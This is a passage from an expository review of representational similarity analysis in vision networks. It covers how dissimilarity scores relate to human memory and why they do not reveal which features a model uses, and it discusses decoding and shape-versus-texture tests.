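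Because of the magnitude of its activation pattern, an image can be the most distinct by one measure and the least distinct by the other. Suppose four images produce the patterns P = (2, 1, 1, 0), Q = (2, 1, 0, 1), R = (0, 2, 1, 1) and S = (6, 3, 2, 1) at a late layer.

| Image | Response magnitude | Dissimilarity score (plain average) | Euclidean distance to nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
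| P | 2.45 | 0.685 | 1.41 |
| Q | 2.45 | 0.748 | 1.41 |
| R | 2.45 | 1.522 | 2.45 |
| S | 7.07 | 0.622 | 4.69 |

S has the lowest dissimilarity score because its pattern of activation across units is similar to those of P and Q. It is also the furthest from its nearest neighbour in Euclidean distance because its activations are much larger. If people remember images like S well, researchers who use correlation will conclude that similarity helps memory, while those who use Euclidean distance will conclude that distinctness helps it.

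This explanation fits both results, but magnitude is probably not the only factor. Lin and colleagues report that distance to the nearest neighbour always predicted memory better than magnitude did. They also measured reconstruction error, the difference between a layer's activations and a version rebuilt from a compressed code. According to the journal's *Peer Review Information*, one referee objected that this error was misleading unless divided by response magnitude, and that dividing might reverse the result.

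The supplement to the final article, *Images with harder-to-reconstruct visual representations leave stronger memory traces*, includes that check. After the division, the correlation between reconstruction error and memory was 0.08 at the last pooling layer, and 0.42 and 0.37 at the two fully connected layers. Magnitude therefore seems to account for most of the effect at the pooling layer and much less of it at the fully connected layers. Distinctness could be checked in the same way, by dividing every activation pattern by its length before looking for nearest neighbours.

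A recent model of recognition memory measures distinctness and response strength separately. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Computational Model of Continuous Recognition Memory for Natural Images*, treat each memory as a noisy point that drifts over time. A person reports having seen an image if some stored point lies close enough to it. The noise for image *x* is

$$\sigma(x)=s_0\exp\left(\gamma T(x)-\beta A(x)\right)$$

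where *T* is the image's average cosine similarity to its 300 nearest neighbours, and *A* is its average activation in the last block of CORnet-S. The constants *s*<sub>0</sub>, γ and β come from fitting the model to people's responses. An image has more noise if it has close neighbours or evokes a weak response, and more noise makes it harder to match with its own memory.

Zhao and colleagues fitted the model to four data sets, the largest with about six million responses from 20,578 people. Accurate predictions of individual responses required both distinctness and response strength. Cosine similarity ignores magnitude, so this is good evidence that distinctness matters independently of response strength. The model's main version takes *T* from CLIP, which represents high-level features, so its results are also evidence against the idea that high-level similarity generally helps memory.

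### Other differences between the studies

Response magnitude is only one of several differences that could explain the conflict.

| | Koch and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctness | Average correlation with 999 other scenes | Euclidean distance to the nearest of about 10,000 scenes |
| Response magnitude | Ignored | Included |
| Network | AlexNet, trained on objects | VGG-16, trained on objects and places |
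| Last layer tested | Class scores | Second fully connected layer, just before the class scores |
| Scenes analysed | The 100 most extreme at each layer | All 2,221 |
| Memory test | Surprise test with new scenes from the same categories | Reporting repeats |
| Memory measure | Hits and false alarms separately | Hits minus false alarms |

The memory measure is the least likely explanation, because combining hits with false alarms widens the conflict by increasing the advantage for similar scenes at layer 8.

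The last layer tested could matter more. AlexNet's layer 8 gives scores for classes that are mostly objects, so a high dissimilarity score there is a poor measure of whether the scene in a photograph, such as a bar or a glacier, is unusual. Lin and colleagues did not test the class scores, and their network had also learned 365 types of place.

Using only the most extreme scenes could also hide a curved relationship. If people remember moderately similar scenes best, memory for the two extremes could differ slightly in either direction, depending on where the cut-offs fall. The choice between the average and the nearest neighbour could also matter.

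In a study by Hovhannisyan and colleagues using 995 pictures of objects, people judged whether each object was living and took a recognition test about a day later. The researchers measured distinctness by the entropy of the activations at AlexNet's layers 3, 6 and 8, and entered all three layers into one regression along with properties such as brightness and how often the object's name occurs in English. Higher entropy at layers 3 and 8 went with more hits, while higher entropy at layer 6 went with fewer.

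False alarms followed the same pattern at all three layers. People therefore called objects with high values at layer 8 "old" more often whether or not they had studied them, which is different from remembering them better. Entropy also differs from a dissimilarity score, so this study doesn't settle the conflict.

A direct test would compute both measures at every layer of both networks for both sets of scenes, then compare results that differ in only one of these choices. If the result at late layers reverses when the measure includes response magnitude, magnitude is the likely cause, but if it reverses only at the class scores, the likely cause is the choice of layer. For now, there is more evidence that distinctness at late layers helps memory. The layer 8 result is best treated as a finding about AlexNet's class scores and one collection of scenes.

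### Separating layers with image triplets

The confounding between layers is easier to prevent than to correct. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues did this for similarity judgements with their image triplets, in which they call the reference image the root. The first alternative's advantage over the second in similarity to the root, at the late and early layers, is

$$D_{\text{high}}=r_{\text{high}}(\text{root},1)-r_{\text{high}}(\text{root},2)$$

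$$D_{\text{low}}=r_{\text{low}}(\text{root},1)-r_{\text{low}}(\text{root},2)$$

Here *r* is the Pearson correlation between two activation patterns. Suppose the first alternative correlates with the root at 0.7 in the late layer and 0.2 in the early one, and the second correlates at 0.3 and 0.5, respectively. Then *D*<sub>high</sub> is 0.4 and *D*<sub>low</sub> is −0.3. The first alternative is more similar to the root in the late layer and the second is more similar in the early layer, so the person's choice indicates which similarity carries more weight.

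Such conflicts are uncommon in random triplets, because images that are alike at one layer tend to be alike at another. The selection program therefore set target values for both differences, in multiples of each layer's standard deviation, and chose the sign of *D*<sub>low</sub> at random. It then searched a subset of the THINGS photographs for triplets close to these targets, using each image only once.

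In the finished set, *D*<sub>low</sub> (from VGG-16's third pooling layer) and *D*<sub>high</sub> (from its last fully connected layer) had a correlation of 0.13, so they shared less than 2% of their variance. With so little overlap, a regression can estimate their effects almost independently.

Seventeen people each completed 300 trials. They saw the root for two seconds and then had 750 milliseconds to choose the alternative that looked more like it. Similarity at the late layer had a strong effect on their choices (*Z* = 34.2), and similarity at the early layer had a weaker effect in the same direction (*Z* = 11.0). People were less likely to choose the alternative that was more similar to the root at the late layer when the other alternative was more similar at the early layer.

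The early-layer result, however, depends on the network. When Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues calculated the same differences with CORnet-S, its late layer predicted choices better than VGG-16's did, but its early layers had no detectable effect. They note that they had chosen the triplets with VGG-16, which puts CORnet-S at a disadvantage. The low correlation of 0.13 applies only to the two layers used to choose the triplets, and other pairs of layers may be more strongly correlated.

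A similar problem arises within VGG-16. When the first fully connected layer replaced the last as the late layer, the effect of the third pooling layer fell from *Z* = 11.0 to *Z* = 2.8. The first fully connected layer also predicted choices better than the last. Much of the apparent effect of early similarity may therefore come from properties that the first fully connected layer also represents but the last one doesn't.

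The regression models included only random intercepts, so they did not allow people to differ in how much weight they gave each layer. Because of this and the small sample of 17 participants, the *Z* values probably exaggerate how certain the results are for people in general. The researchers also paid participants for choosing the alternative that was more similar at the late layer. Participants received no feedback, so they couldn't learn this rule, but knowing that there was a correct answer may have influenced how they judged similarity.

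### Applying the same idea to memory

For memory, the equivalent design needs four groups of photographs: those distinct at both layers, at only the earlier one, at only the later one, and at neither. The sets of Koch and colleagues contain 17 scenes that are similar at layer 1 and discriminable at layer 8, six with the reverse pattern, and none that are similar at both layers or discriminable at both. A collection of 1,000 scenes is therefore too small to fill all four groups with such extreme images.

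A larger collection or less extreme cut-offs would help. In their experiment with rapidly flashing scenes, Lin and colleagues crossed distinctness with reconstruction error by taking scenes from the top and bottom 30% on each measure. They filled four groups of 48, even though the two measures are closely related. A study of layers could do the same with the scores from layers 1 and 8, and match the groups on response magnitude. Its statistical model should include random effects for both photographs and participants.

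Researchers can also vary the wrong answers (distractors) in a memory test instead of the images people study. In *Convolutional neural networks uncover the dynamics of human visual memory representations*, Zohar, Kozak and colleagues (2024) tested memory with distractors that resembled the target at either low or high layers of a network. If people struggle most with distractors that are similar at high layers, their memory probably relies on the features those layers represent. In working memory, which holds information for a few seconds, people relied about equally on low-level and high-level representations. After a few minutes, and still the next day, they relied more on high-level ones.

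This finding suggests that layer 1 may matter less as the delay grows, so memory studies with different delays could disagree even if they used the same images and scores.

### Choosing image pairs for rats and people

Schnell, Leemans and colleagues (2023), in *A computationally informed comparison between the strategies of rodents and humans*, used network layers to choose images for comparing rats with humans. They trained 11 rats and 45 people to pick out one of two artificial objects that differed in body curvature and in the alignment of three attached spheres. They then tested both species on new versions of the objects that varied in rotation, size, position and lighting.

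To choose the final test images, the researchers trained a linear classifier on each of 13 processing steps in AlexNet, using the objects from the training phase. They then drew 10,000 random pairs of objects and calculated how clearly the classifiers separated each pair. They kept seven pairs that only the late layers separated well and seven that only the early layers separated well. Recombining the objects within each group gave 49 test pairs of each kind.

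Rats were correct on 64.8% of trials with the pairs suited to early layers and 56.5% with those suited to late layers (chance was 50% for both). People did better on the pairs suited to late layers. The difference between the species was significant. A general difference in ability can't explain it, because that wouldn't reverse which kind of pair was easier.

Across the study's 287 test pairs, the later convolutional layers best predicted which pairs the rats found easy, while the fully connected layers best predicted which pairs people found easy. But a simple measure of brightness also had a correlation of 0.39 with the rats' performance, so the convolutional layers may predict that performance partly because the rats were choosing the darker object.

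## Why the scores do not show which features the model uses

AlexNet's convolutional layers predicted which pairs of objects the rats found easy, but the rats may have been choosing the darker object. A similar doubt applies to the network. A high layer 5 score for photographs taken under red light would not by itself show that AlexNet relies on colour to classify them. That conclusion combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

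| Claim | What it means for red light at layer 5 |
|---|---|
| The feature shapes the scores | The colour of the light accounts for a sizeable part of the dissimilarities between images |
| The layer represents the feature | A decoder can read the colour of the light from a new image's activation pattern |
| The model uses the feature | Changing the colour of the light changes the model's output in the expected way |

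The scores can't settle whether the model uses a feature. Layer 5's activation patterns depend on the weights of layers 1 to 5, but the output also depends on layers 6 to 8. If someone edited layer 6's weights to cancel every difference that colour makes to layer 5, the network would no longer use colour, but the scores for layers 1 to 5 would stay the same.

A network can't use a feature unless information about it passes through every layer on the way to the output. But that information may take up so little of the activation patterns that it hardly affects the scores.

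### Used, but almost invisible

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small, fully connected network to output two features of a list of 32 inputs, each 0 or 1. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. After training, the network output both features perfectly on new lists.

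Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, then used linear regression to predict the activations in the last hidden layer from each feature separately. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard feature only about 5%.

To see what this does to distances, write an activation pattern as the mean pattern plus ±*a* for the easy feature, ±*b* for the hard one, and a remainder. If both values of each feature are equally common, the easy feature contributes a variance of |*a*|² and the hard one |*b*|². Changing only the easy feature moves the pattern by 2*a*, and changing only the hard one moves it by 2*b*, so the ratio of the squared distances is

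$$\frac{|2a|^2}{|2b|^2}=\frac{|a|^2}{|b|^2}\approx\frac{0.50}{0.05}=10$$

The easy feature therefore moves a pattern about ten times as far in squared distance, or 3.2 times as far in ordinary distance. Dissimilarity scores will mostly reflect the easy feature, even though the network needs both features equally.

The output layer can use such a small difference if it is consistent, because weights 3.2 times as large make up for the smaller shift. Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that the network used both features. When they shifted the patterns along either feature's direction, the network's answers for that feature flipped and its other answers did not change.

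Methods that keep only the largest sources of variation can miss the hard feature entirely. When the researchers kept only the two directions in which the patterns varied most, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature, but it was at chance on the hard feature until they kept at least four directions.

Convolutional networks have similar imbalances, though their direction is harder to predict. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to classify the colour, texture and shape of an object in synthetic images. At the last pooling layer, colour explained the most variance in ordinary convolutional networks, while shape explained the most in residual networks. Both kinds learned colour fastest and shape slowest. When each image had three objects and each feature had two possible answers, both kinds represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. The same photograph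 could therefore be distinct for its colour in one network and for its shape in another, even if both networks classify all three features accurately.

### Where the imbalance comes from

The order of learning is part of the cause. The small network learned the easy feature almost immediately, and features that a network learns early tend to take up more of its activation patterns. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

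The other main cause is that a network can represent a hard feature in several ways. Suppose the feature is whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Network A has one unit that is active when at least one input is on, and another that is active unless both are on. Network B has one unit that is active when only the first input is on, and another that is active when only the second is on.

| Inputs | Pattern in network A | Pattern in network B | Exactly one on? |
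|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | No |
| 0, 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | Yes |
| 1, 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | Yes |
| 1, 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | No |

Both networks can compute the answer by adding the values of their two units, though A must then subtract 1. In A, the two "yes" inputs have identical patterns and the two "no" inputs are the furthest apart. In B, the reverse is true. The other four pairs have a squared distance of 1 in both networks, so the squared distances in A and B have a correlation of −1 across the six pairs, even though the networks compute the same function.

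To allow for such alternatives, Lampinen and colleagues measured the variance explained by every combination of the inputs that determine the hard feature. With this measure, the gap disappeared when the network had learned the hard feature first, but a large gap remained when it had learned both features together. This analysis needs a complete list of the ways to compute the feature, and nobody has such a list for a dog's breed.

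Features present in 10% of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. Part of the difference is arithmetic, because a yes-or-no feature that occurs with probability *p* and always shifts the pattern by the same amount contributes variance in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 for the rare feature and 0.25 for the common one.

These imbalances make comparisons between models misleading. Lampinen and colleagues compared dissimilarity matrices from networks trained on different combinations of features, with five networks per combination. Networks that computed both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one, and very different from those that computed only the hard one. Networks trained on several hard features looked less like one another than like networks trained on easy features of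 the same inputs. The 2024 experiments gave similar results with Euclidean and cosine distance, so switching to cosine distance, which ignores response magnitude, doesn't solve the problem.

### The same function with different scores

In a rectified network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged. Suppose we rescale the third unit this way in the earlier example of two dogs and a motorcycle. The first dog's pattern changes from (3, 0, 1, 0) to (3, 0, 10, 0), and the motorcycle's from (0, 2, 1, 1) to (0, 2, 10, 1). Their correlation rises from −0.87 to 0.89, so their dissimilarity drops from 1.87 to 0.11, even though the model's output for each image is the same as before.

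Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much freedom of this kind a network has. They studied linear networks with one hidden layer, where the input *x* produces the hidden pattern *W*<sub>1</sub>*x* and the output *W*<sub>2</sub>*W*<sub>1</sub>*x*. For any invertible matrix *Q*,

$$W_2W_1x=(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)x$$

The output is unchanged, but each hidden pattern *h* becomes *Qh*. Rotations and reflections preserve the distances between patterns, but most other choices of *Q* change them. This leaves so much freedom that the researchers could arrange the hidden patterns in the shape of an elephant without affecting how well the network did its task.

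They did something similar with a rectified network of 1,024 hidden units trained to recognise handwritten digits. They altered its activations for 1,024 training images until the activations, displayed together, looked like a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted digit for any image in the training set. Conversely, changing only the output weights changes the network's function but leaves its hidden-layer scores identical.

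Ordinary training rarely produces networks that look this arbitrary, and Braun and colleagues offer a reason. In their linear networks, robustness to noise in the weights restricts the dissimilarity matrix to one that reflects the task, while accuracy on new data and robustness to noisy inputs do not. Noise in a unit's outgoing weights does more damage when its activations are large, and noise in its incoming weights does more damage when its outgoing weights are large. The most robust solutions keep both activations and outgoing weights small, and they all have the same similarity matrix.

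Rectified networks behaved similarly. The researchers trained eight of them on handwritten digits, then rescaled units, duplicated units or added idle ones without changing the function each network computed. The altered networks lost accuracy faster than the originals as noise in the weights increased. This makes it more plausible that a trained network's scores reflect its task. But the proof covers only linear networks with one hidden layer, so it doesn't guarantee this for AlexNet.

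### Four units and an arrow

The scores can also change even when the units keep the same response shape and spacing. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives an example of four units that respond to a direction, such as the way an arrow points.

Each unit has a preferred direction, 90 degrees from the next unit's. Its activation is the cosine of the angle between the arrow and that direction, with negative values set to zero. The offset is the first unit's preferred direction. The table gives the patterns for arrows at 0, 90 and 270 degrees, and their dissimilarity scores, computed using Pearson correlation and a plain average.

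| Arrow | Pattern, offset 0° | Score, offset 0° | Pattern, offset 45° | Score, offset 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1.333 | (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) | 1 |
| 90° | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1.333 | (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) | 1.5 |
| 270° | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1.333 | (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71) | 1.5 |

At offset 0, each arrow activates a different unit, so every pair has a correlation of −1/3 and a dissimilarity of 1.333. At offset 45 degrees, the arrow at 0 degrees shares one active unit with each of the others, so its correlation with each is 0 and its dissimilarity is 1. The arrows at 90 and 270 degrees each activate the two units that the other does not, so their correlation is −1 and their dissimilarity is 2. The arrow at 0 degrees therefore scores (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and the others score (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5.

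A linear readout recovers the arrow's direction equally well at either offset. Its horizontal coordinate is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by the cosine of its unit's preferred direction. The vertical coordinate uses the sine instead. With the arrow at 0 degrees and the offset at 45 degrees, the horizontal coordinate is 0.71 × 0.71 + 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 1 and the vertical one is 0, which are the correct values. Anyone comparing the scores would conclude that the arrow at 0 degrees is less distinct in one network than in the other, even though its direction can be read equally well from both.

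When a fourth arrow is added at 180 degrees, all four arrows score 1.333 at both offsets, because their centred patterns sum to zero, which makes every score *n*/(*n* − 1) = 4/3. The pairwise dissimilarities still differ between the two offsets. At offset 0 all six are 1.333, but at 45 degrees the four pairs of neighbouring arrows have a dissimilarity of 1 and the two opposite pairs have 2. Identical scores therefore don't prove that two networks represent images in the same way.

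The effect also appears in trained networks. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 networks to reproduce an image of a handwritten character at 180 different rotations. Among networks with 15 active units, the similarity between two rotations depended on the network's offset, but its reconstruction error did not (r = 0.03). The more two networks' offsets differed, the less alike their similarity matrices were (r = −0.91).

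The effect is weaker with more units. If the units respond as broadly as in the arrow example, changing the offset can alter the cosine similarity of two arrows 90 degrees apart by up to 0.5 with four units, about 0.10 with eight and about 0.02 with 16. But the effect persists with many units if each responds to only a narrow range of directions. Training can also bring it back, as in one network where 15 units gradually lined up along four directions.

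It isn't clear how much this matters in ordinary image classifiers. Rotating the images changed similarity matrices in three pretrained vision models, including ResNet-18. But Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth note that this doesn't show the representations are functionally equivalent, because recognising objects may depend on their orientation. They also point out that a researcher may want to study the offset itself, for example when asking whether single units respond to one variable or to a mixture.

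Lampinen and colleagues mention an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. A system could therefore use a feature at every step even though no simple decoder could read it. This kind of encryption is too slow for many practical purposes, which may be one reason to expect simpler representations in real networks.

### Visible, but unused

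If every fire engine in a set of photographs is red and every plant is green, a layer that represents only colour gives the same pairwise dissimilarities as one that represents only category. Even a partial correlation can't separate the effects of colour and category in that set.

In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) trained one copy of VGG-16 on ordinary photographs from ten categories. They trained other copies on the same photographs with a single coloured pixel added to each, in a position that revealed the category. These copies learned to rely entirely on the pixel. They classified perfectly when it was there and performed near chance when it was missing, while the normal network ignored it.

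For one copy, the researchers placed the pixels so that the distances between them matched the dissimilarities between categories in the normal network. If cats and dogs had similar activation patterns, for instance, their pixels would be close together. At the last convolutional layer, the dissimilarity matrices of this copy and the normal network matched almost as well as those of two normally trained networks. Someone who saw only the matrices could easily conclude that both networks recognised objects by shape.

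The match was much weaker when the pixel positions were unrelated to the normal network's dissimilarities, and when the researchers removed the pixels from the test images. The match therefore depended on the arrangement of the images, rather than on any similarity in how the networks worked. In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the pixels with small patches and positioned them according to dissimilarities recorded from macaque inferior temporal cortex. A network that relied entirely on the patches matched the macaque data as well as a network trained on ordinary images.

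Dujmović and colleagues argue that real categories form hierarchies that can mislead the analysis in much the same way as deliberately arranged pixels, even though real photographs don't contain such pixels. Dogs resemble cats more than aeroplanes in shape, colour and texture, so dissimilarities based on any of these features may agree. This seems plausible, although the strength of the agreement will vary between image sets. However, *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) compared networks trained on images in which shape and texture were correlated, and the similarity analysis remained most sensitive to the feature that the networks had learned to report, even when the correlation was fairly strong. A partial correlation between features may therefore have only a limited effect on the analysis.

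Similarities among the raw images can cause a false match too. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) found that the first layers of two random residual networks looked very similar, because images with similar pixels tend to produce similar patterns in early layers whatever the weights. Adjusting for input similarity greatly reduced the match, but Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth show that this adjustment doesn't generally remove the effect of the offset in their example.

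A feature can match the dissimilarities even when the network relies on a different one. A layer can also represent a feature that the network has never learned to use. In the experiments with 32 inputs, Lampinen and colleagues could read the easy feature from the last hidden layer of an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. The random weights had passed the information along, but the output layer had not yet learned to use it.

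### Feeding brain activity into a network

A match between a brain region and a network layer also does not show which features the model uses. Cichy and colleagues found that early layers matched early visual areas and later layers matched later ones. Sexton and Love (2022) object in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface* that such results rest on shared variance, or variation that the brain and the network have in common whether or not it contributes to recognising objects.

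They tried a stricter test on three existing data sets of brain activity, recorded while people or monkeys looked at images. They learned a linear mapping from that activity to the activations of one VGG-16 layer. Then, for images they had not used to learn the mapping, they replaced the layer's activations with the mapped brain activity and ran the later layers as usual. If a brain region and a layer perform the same function, a recording made while someone looks at a car should make the network output "car".

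In the two human data sets, every visual region, even the primary visual cortex, worked best when it fed into a late layer. Recordings from macaques gave the same result for the intermediate area V4 and the inferior temporal cortex. But when Sexton and Love analysed the shared variance in the macaque data, they found the usual match between early areas and early layers.

One proposed explanation is that most activity in early areas reflects low-level features, while a smaller part carries information about the object, sent back from later areas. The timing in the macaque recordings fits this explanation. Overall activity in V4 at first predicted later activity in the inferior temporal cortex, but for the information that could drive the network's answer, the influence initially ran from the inferior temporal cortex to V4.

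Sexton and Love report that VGG-16 tends to remove added noise over successive layers, and that their method can pick out early layers when the input is an image instead of brain data. These findings weaken the objection that mapping errors have more layers in which to grow if they enter early. However, the test shows which information VGG-16 can use, and the brain may use the same activity differently or not at all. In layer profiles, the variation that most affects a comparison need not be the variation that determines the network's answer.

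### When similarity analysis recovers the right features

Simulations can measure how often an analysis identifies the right features, because the researchers decide which features produce the response. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*, used simulations to compare multiple regression with similarity analysis. Each simulated data set had 200 stimuli with 20 features and one response per stimulus, such as a reaction time. The correct model contained all 20 features. The rival model had random substitutes for five of the features that affected the response.

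Regression estimated a weight for each feature and predicted the response directly. The similarity analysis weighted all features equally, computed the dissimilarity of every pair of stimuli as one minus their Pearson correlation, and then calculated the Pearson correlation between these dissimilarities and the differences in response. The table shows how often each method selected the correct model in 1,000 simulations.

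| How the response arises | Regression | Similarity analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of ten features | 94.2% | 91.6% |
| Same, with the ten unused features strongly correlated | 93.8% | 76.1% |
| Same, with 40 independent unused features added | 90.0% | 98.5% |
| Main dimension of the stimuli's dissimilarities | 97.1% | 99.0% |
| Same, passed through an S-shaped curve | 95.9% | 99.0% |

When the response was a simple weighted sum, the methods did not differ significantly. Similarity analysis did significantly better when the response followed an S-shaped curve along the main dimension of the dissimilarities. That advantage depended on using the same distance measure that had generated the response. With Euclidean distance, similarity analysis's success rate on the S-shaped responses fell to 83.4%.

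The drop to 76.1% is the most relevant result for dissimilarity scores. Ten strongly correlated features act almost like one large feature, so they can dominate the dissimilarities even when they have no effect on the response. Regression can reduce their weights to near zero, but a similarity analysis that weights all features equally can't make this adjustment. A dissimilarity score likewise includes every unit in a layer, regardless of how much weight the next layer gives that unit.

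Unused features don't always do harm, as the rise to 98.5% shows. A likely reason is that correlation subtracts each stimulus's average across features. With only 20 features, that average contains much of the signal, because the response depends on the sum of ten of them. Adding unrelated features dilutes the signal in the average, so subtracting the average removes less of the signal.

Learning weights for the features doesn't guarantee a better choice of model. In simulated brain recordings with low noise, learning weights raised the correct model's match to the data from 0.367 to 0.616, but it also raised the rival's from 0.333 to 0.585. With more noise, it made the choice no more accurate and sometimes less so. A closer match is therefore weak evidence for a set of features unless the alternatives match clearly less well. Even the best analysis in these simulations was tested only on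 choosing between two models, one of them correct, while a researcher's list of candidate features for a real network may not include the right ones.

### What the scores can rule out

Lampinen and colleagues still consider representational analysis useful. In their networks, the features that dominated the activation patterns affected the output, and networks with similar patterns shared some computations. A dominant feature can also influence later learning. In the 2024 experiments, new classifiers trained on a network's activation patterns relied mostly on the easy feature when the easy and hard features both predicted the label well.

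The scores and the patterns behind them can also rule out some features. If two images have exactly the same activation pattern at a layer, no later layer can distinguish them, unless a shortcut carries information past that layer. So if correcting the red light in a photograph leaves the pattern at layer 5 unchanged, the layers after it can't be using the colour of the light. The patterns are identical only if the Euclidean distance between them is 0. A dissimilarity of 0 isn't enough, because Pearson correlation is unaffected by differences in the patterns' averages and response magnitudes. A small distance proves much less, since the next layer may amplify it. An unchanged score also proves much less, because an average can stay the same when individual dissimilarities change, as it does with the four arrows.

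Dissimilarity matrices can also disprove specific claims about a layer. If a layer represented only an object's category, all pictures of the same kind of object would have the same pattern and correlate at 1. In CORnet-S's final layer, THINGS pictures of the same concept correlated at only 0.51 on average, so that layer must also represent differences between individual pictures. Schütt and colleagues used simulated networks and resampled recordings to validate their statistical methods for testing predictions about noisy brain data. Those methods test whether a model predicts the dissimilarities correctly, so a model that passes could still reach its answers differently from the brain.

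Dissimilarity scores are a reasonable guide to which features to test next, as long as researchers don't test only the most prominent ones. Lampinen and colleagues warn that researchers usually rely on analyses like these to choose which features to manipulate, so they may never test a feature that accounts for little of the variance. They recommend starting with a thorough description of the model's behaviour. For example, their small network output two features. Anyone who knew this would notice that the dominant feature explained only half of the outputs, and would keep looking for the other.

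## Testing which features the model uses

Dissimilarity scores can't show that a model uses a feature, so researchers need further tests. Decoding shows whether information about the feature is available at a layer. Changing the images shows whether the model's output depends on the feature, and changing a layer's activations shows whether the output depends on the signal at that layer.

### Decoding a feature from a layer

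To decode a feature, a researcher freezes the network, records one layer's activation patterns and trains a simple classifier, the decoder, to predict the feature from those patterns. The researcher then tests how often the decoder is right about new images.

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, decoded shape and texture from images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a knife with elephant skin. There were 16 shapes and 16 textures, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. Linear decoders applied to AlexNet's convolutional layers identified the shape of 77.9% of the images and the texture of 65.6%.

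AlexNet's own classifications matched the texture for 32.1% of the images and the shape for only 19.3%, so the figures above don't mean that it classifies mainly by shape. Decoding accuracy for shape fell in the fully connected layers, so the network seems to lose some of the shape information before the output.

A decoder can also learn part of the task itself. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, trained decoders to mark which pixels of a photograph belong to an object, using the last convolutional stage of ResNet-50. They scored each decoder by how well the area it marked overlapped the true one. A one-layer decoder scored 70.6% on the trained network and 48.0% on an untrained one. A three-layer decoder scored 79.8% and 58.0%. The stronger decoder gained about ten points even on the untrained network, so decoding results need to be compared with those from an untrained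 network.

Poor decoding is weak evidence that a feature is absent, because a linear decoder can miss information that later layers could still extract. The evidence is much stronger if a more flexible decoder also fails when trained on plenty of images.

### Images with conflicting cues

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether shape or texture determines how an image is classified when the two conflict. They had first tried silhouettes and edge drawings, on which networks did much worse than people, but this may be only because networks trained on photographs are unfamiliar with drawings.

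They therefore used style transfer, a technique that repaints one image with the surface appearance of another. They started with 160 photographs of objects from 16 categories and 48 images of textures, all of which four networks classified correctly. They combined these into 1,280 images, including one of a cat with elephant skin. People and networks then assigned each image to one of the 16 categories. The table shows how the answers divided between shape and texture, leaving out answers that matched neither.

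| | Matched the shape | Matched the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

In a similar test by Hermann and colleagues, ResNet-50's answers matched the shape for 11.7% of images and the texture for 48.4%. Counting only these answers gives a shape share of 19.5%, which leaves out the roughly 40% of answers that matched neither cue.

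The preference depends heavily on training. When Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, its shape share rose from 22% to 81%. Hermann and colleagues raised the shape share from 19.5% to 62.2% with more ordinary changes, including colour distortion, blur, noise, milder cropping and longer training, but accuracy on normal photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

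Later work found several problems with the images. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the repainted surfaces also carry colour and fragments of outline from the texture image. The texture fills the background as well as the object, so it covers more area than the shape. People also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

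The background strongly affects measured shape preference. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports a test in which the conflicting texture appeared only on the object. Removing the texture from the background raised the shape preference of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted images had raised it in the standard test.

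Some of the cues are also hard to recognise. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked people to identify the shapes and textures and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. The researchers also object to reporting only the ratio of shape to texture answers. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same ratio as one that identifies 80% and 20%.

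### Suppressing one kind of feature at a time

Even with perfect images, a conflict test shows only which cue a network follows when the two indicate different classes. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the shape and the fur both indicate "cat", and a network may need either or both. Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one kind of feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained.

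The researchers used 800 photographs from 16 categories. To disrupt global shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

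| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
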